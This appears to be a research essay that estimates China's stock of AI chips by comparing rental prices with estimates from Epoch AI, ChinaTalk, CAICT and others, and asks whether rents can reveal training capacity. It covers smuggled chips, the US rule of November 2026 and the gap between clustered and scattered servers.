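There are no Chinese H100 rents for those months, but world rents on one-year contracts were only about 6% higher than a year earlier. The elasticity would have to be about 14 to produce so small a rise, and that is hard to believe. CAICT's own revenue figures imply that lessors earned less per unit of computing than before, which would fit the formula only if customers wanted more GPU time as it became more expensive. CAICT was probably not measuring demand and supply in the formula's sense, so its figures can't be used to calculate an elasticity.

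### Chips that are not for rent

Even with a known elasticity, the formula covers only the rentable stock. If the chips that companies keep for themselves do not change in number, the growth of the total is:

rentable share × growth of the rentable stock

Suppose a country has one million AI chips. Doubling the number for rent would add 100,000 chips if 10% of the total were for rent, and 400,000 if 40% were, so the same fall in rents could accompany either increase.

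The supply of chips for rent can grow without any new imports. A company that stops training models and rents out its servers adds to that supply, as some Chinese companies did in 2024.

Outside China, a little under half of AI chips may be available to rent. The 2026 post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with about 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services leaves about 16 million. Also excluding chips set aside for America's leading AI laboratories leaves about 9 million for rent, or 45% of the original total.

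No similar figure seems to exist for China, but large companies clearly take many of the legal imports. *The H20 Problem*, from the American policy institute IFP, describes pending exports of more than 1.3 million H20s to ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other technology companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought only about 1.5 million H20s in all. But Alibaba and Tencent also sell cloud services, so some of their H20s may be for rent.

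Smuggled chips may be more likely than other chips to reach the rental market, because large companies worry more about breaking US rules than small lessors do. If so, rents are better evidence about smuggled H100s than about the H20s and Huawei chips that make up much of the stock.

### Counting the chips directly

Most direct counts use H100 equivalents, which undervalue some chips by comparing only peak speed. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, although ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running trained models because of its fast memory.

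One of Epoch AI's two estimates of China's stock starts from sales. Epoch infers Nvidia's legal sales to China from the company's revenue, which gives a median of 400,000 H100 equivalents, and attributes all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers. On this basis, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's computing power at just over 5%, or a little more than one million H100 equivalents. This excludes smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. Adding Epoch's median estimate for smuggling would raise the total to nearly two million.

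The other method uses customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. The records are informative because manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as 何映辰 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*, a Taiwanese news report. China's share is 18% by number of chips, so its average chip is only about half as powerful as the average elsewhere:

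(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.51

ChinaTalk published two estimates in the spring of 2026. In the first, Aqib Zakaria added up four sources of computing power:

| Source | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
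| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

More than a third of this total is outside China. The chips inside the country come to about 1.8 million H100 equivalents, close to Epoch's total including smuggled chips.

In the second, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino worked backwards from the work that Chinese AI systems do. He estimated that inference would keep 237,000 H100 equivalents running constantly, and assumed that inference chips are busy 55% of the time. For training, he divided a year's GPU-hours by the 2,336 hours that a training chip works in a year. Finally, he assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in operation at any moment:

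inference: 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000

training: 298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000

whole stock: (431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The match is striking because the two authors worked separately, but it depends largely on the 20% figure. Corvino considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible, and his estimate would be 5.6 million chips at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. He based those percentages on conversations and common estimates, and claims about idle Chinese data centres are unreliable. His assumptions also imply that the average chip is in use less than 10% of the time, since the training hours would occupy only another 34,000 chips all year.

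The inference estimate is also shaky. For business customers, Corvino assumes that an H100 handles 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, the 140 trillion tokens a day that Chinese models were processing by March 2026 would require 7.3 million H100s, about 31 times his figure. Many of those tokens were probably input, which takes less computing than output. Still, changing one conversion rate can greatly change a demand-side estimate.

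Official totals are lower or similar. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision for June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. A reader's comment on Zakaria's article cites a government speech that gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of the year, or about 1.6 million H100s if the precision is the same.

A recent claim could push the estimates up. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, write for SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Epoch's estimates of power use, including the rest of the server and network, are 1,472 watts for each H100 and 2,080 for each B200, which counts as 2.5 H100s:

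if all were H100s: 1.5 billion ÷ 1,472 ≈ 1.0 million H100 equivalents

if all were B200s: 1.5 billion ÷ 2,080 × 2.5 ≈ 1.8 million

Both results are well above Epoch's median of 660,000 smuggled chips, though Epoch's estimate only runs through the end of 2025. If the gigawatts refer to the chips alone, the number of chips is even higher.

CNAS and RAND, also often cited in this debate, have not counted China's whole stock of AI chips. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* covers only smuggled chips. RAND compares China with the United States, and Tao cites its view that America's advantage in high-performance GPU clusters could be as much as tenfold. Epoch's customs data imply about a sevenfold advantage in all AI computing.

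### Could rents show which estimate is right?

Suppose China's stock grows from one million chips to two million in one estimate, and from two million to four million in another. Supply doubles in both, so with the same growth in demand, the formula predicts the same change in rents. To choose between the estimates, an analyst would need to know how much GPU time Chinese customers want at a given price, which is as uncertain as the number of chips.

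Epoch's range for smuggled chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. Adding about 1.2 million legal and Chinese-made ones gives a total of 1.5 million to 2.8 million. With the same demand and an elasticity of 1, rents would be 47% lower at the high end of that range than at the low end. A difference that large would be easy to see even in poor price data, but Corvino's estimate varies by a factor of three depending on how busy the chips are assumed to be, which is more than enough to hide the difference.

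Until recently, renting abroad blurred the signal further by keeping Chinese rents near the world price, whatever the size of the domestic stock.

The US rule of November 2026 may provide a better test, because it should send some Chinese customers home. Suppose that all the demand now served abroad returned to a domestic stock of 1.8 million H100 equivalents, and that the elasticity is 1. Zakaria's low, middle and high estimates for chips rented abroad then predict different increases in rent:

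600,000 abroad: (1.8 + 0.6) ÷ 1.8 ≈ 1.33, or 33%

1 million abroad: (1.8 + 1.0) ÷ 1.8 ≈ 1.56, or 56%

1.8 million abroad: (1.8 + 1.8) ÷ 1.8 = 2, or 100%

The real effect will be more complicated because some foreign leases will continue, Washington may grant licences, and many returning customers will not accept Huawei chips. If the returning customers all compete for the chips available to rent, rents could rise much more. Even so, if Chinese rents barely move relative to world rents during 2027, the highest estimate of computing rented abroad will look doubtful.

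### Checks that rents do allow

Rents are more useful for testing a claim that supply has changed suddenly. The official totals imply that China's computing power doubled in the second half of 2025. At an elasticity of 1, rents would have halved if all the new capacity had been for rent and demand had not changed. Yet an H100 server rented for 65,000 yuan a month in June 2026, only 13% less than in October 2024. Perhaps demand doubled as well, or the new chips were not for rent. Officials may also have changed how they counted. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit figures would double its reported computing power. The small fall in rent is a reason to check the official totals, but it can't show which explanation is right.

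Rental offers can also provide a minimum number of chips, if the seller names a site and the servers are real. The 32 H100 servers that SMM described in Inner Mongolia and the 64 due to start up in Xinjiang add up to 768 GPUs. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) similarly treat their data on verified Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound. These minimums are unlikely to overstate the total, but they are very low. Adding up anonymous offers would be less reliable, because several brokers may be advertising the same machine.

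A rent can expose an implausible estimate, too. CAICT valued the rental market at 68 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026. At June's rent, one H100 with a permanent tenant earns about 24,400 yuan in a quarter:

68 billion ÷ 24,400 ≈ 2.8 million H100s

That is about a million more chips than China has in total by Zakaria's count, and large companies keep many of China's chips for their own use. CAICT's total must therefore include much besides GPU rent, so dividing it by a rent can't show what share of the chips is available to rent.

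### Scattered servers and a single cluster

A low rent can make a large training run look easy to arrange. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model on H800s, which are about as fast as H100s. At June's Chinese rent, that much time would cost:

2.788 million × 11.3 ≈ 31.5 million yuan, or $4.6 million

Many companies could afford this, but finishing in about two months takes roughly 2,000 GPUs, or 256 servers, working together. In July 2026, no single supplier could deliver even 128 H100 servers.

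Buying the same hours from dozens of small data centres would not work, because the GPUs in an ordinary training run must constantly combine their results. Take a model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, one full set of updates is 200 gigabytes. The internet connection in SMM's standard rental terms carries at most 1 gigabit a second, while the network ports on Nvidia's own H100 server carry 3,200:

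over the internet connection: 200 × 8 ÷ 1 = 1,600 seconds, or 27 minutes

over the cluster network: 200 × 8 ÷ 3,200 = 0.5 seconds

With 2,000 GPUs, the calculations between two exchanges might take only a few seconds, so on the slow connection the chips would spend almost all their time waiting. Exchanging updates less often reduces the problem, but does not make scattered servers as effective as a cluster.

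The distance between the user and the chips matters far less. Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use computing abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data back and forth. A reader objected that this delay should not stop them and that Chinese limits on exporting user data were a bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right about the delay, since the chips in a Malaysian cluster exchange updates with one another, not with an office in Beijing.

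China's domestic chips are also spread among many developers, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that this and their high defect rate make large training runs harder, though not impossible. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that matching a cluster of 100,000 B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, nearly half of the 650,000 that Zakaria believes China has acquired. Those chips would all have to be in one place, on a much larger network than the B200 cluster's.

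Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China, but Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that the Huawei site has a capacity of 81,000 H100 equivalents and draws 170 megawatts. That is about 2,100 watts per H100 equivalent, two and a half times what a B200 needs for the same peak speed.

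Some Chinese companies claim to have large clusters. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. The state could also bring more machines together. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* lists centralising computing resources among the steps a Chinese planner might take. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, relays a claim that a fibre network linking 40 cities achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Even if true, this applies to sites on a purpose-built network, not to spare servers in provincial machine rooms.

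The rent for a connected cluster of 128 servers or more would be better evidence of training capacity than the rent for a single server. If clusters rented for far more per server than single servers did, clusters would be scarce even while single servers were cheap. SMM's standard H100 price can't be used to check this, because its terms do not cover the network between servers.
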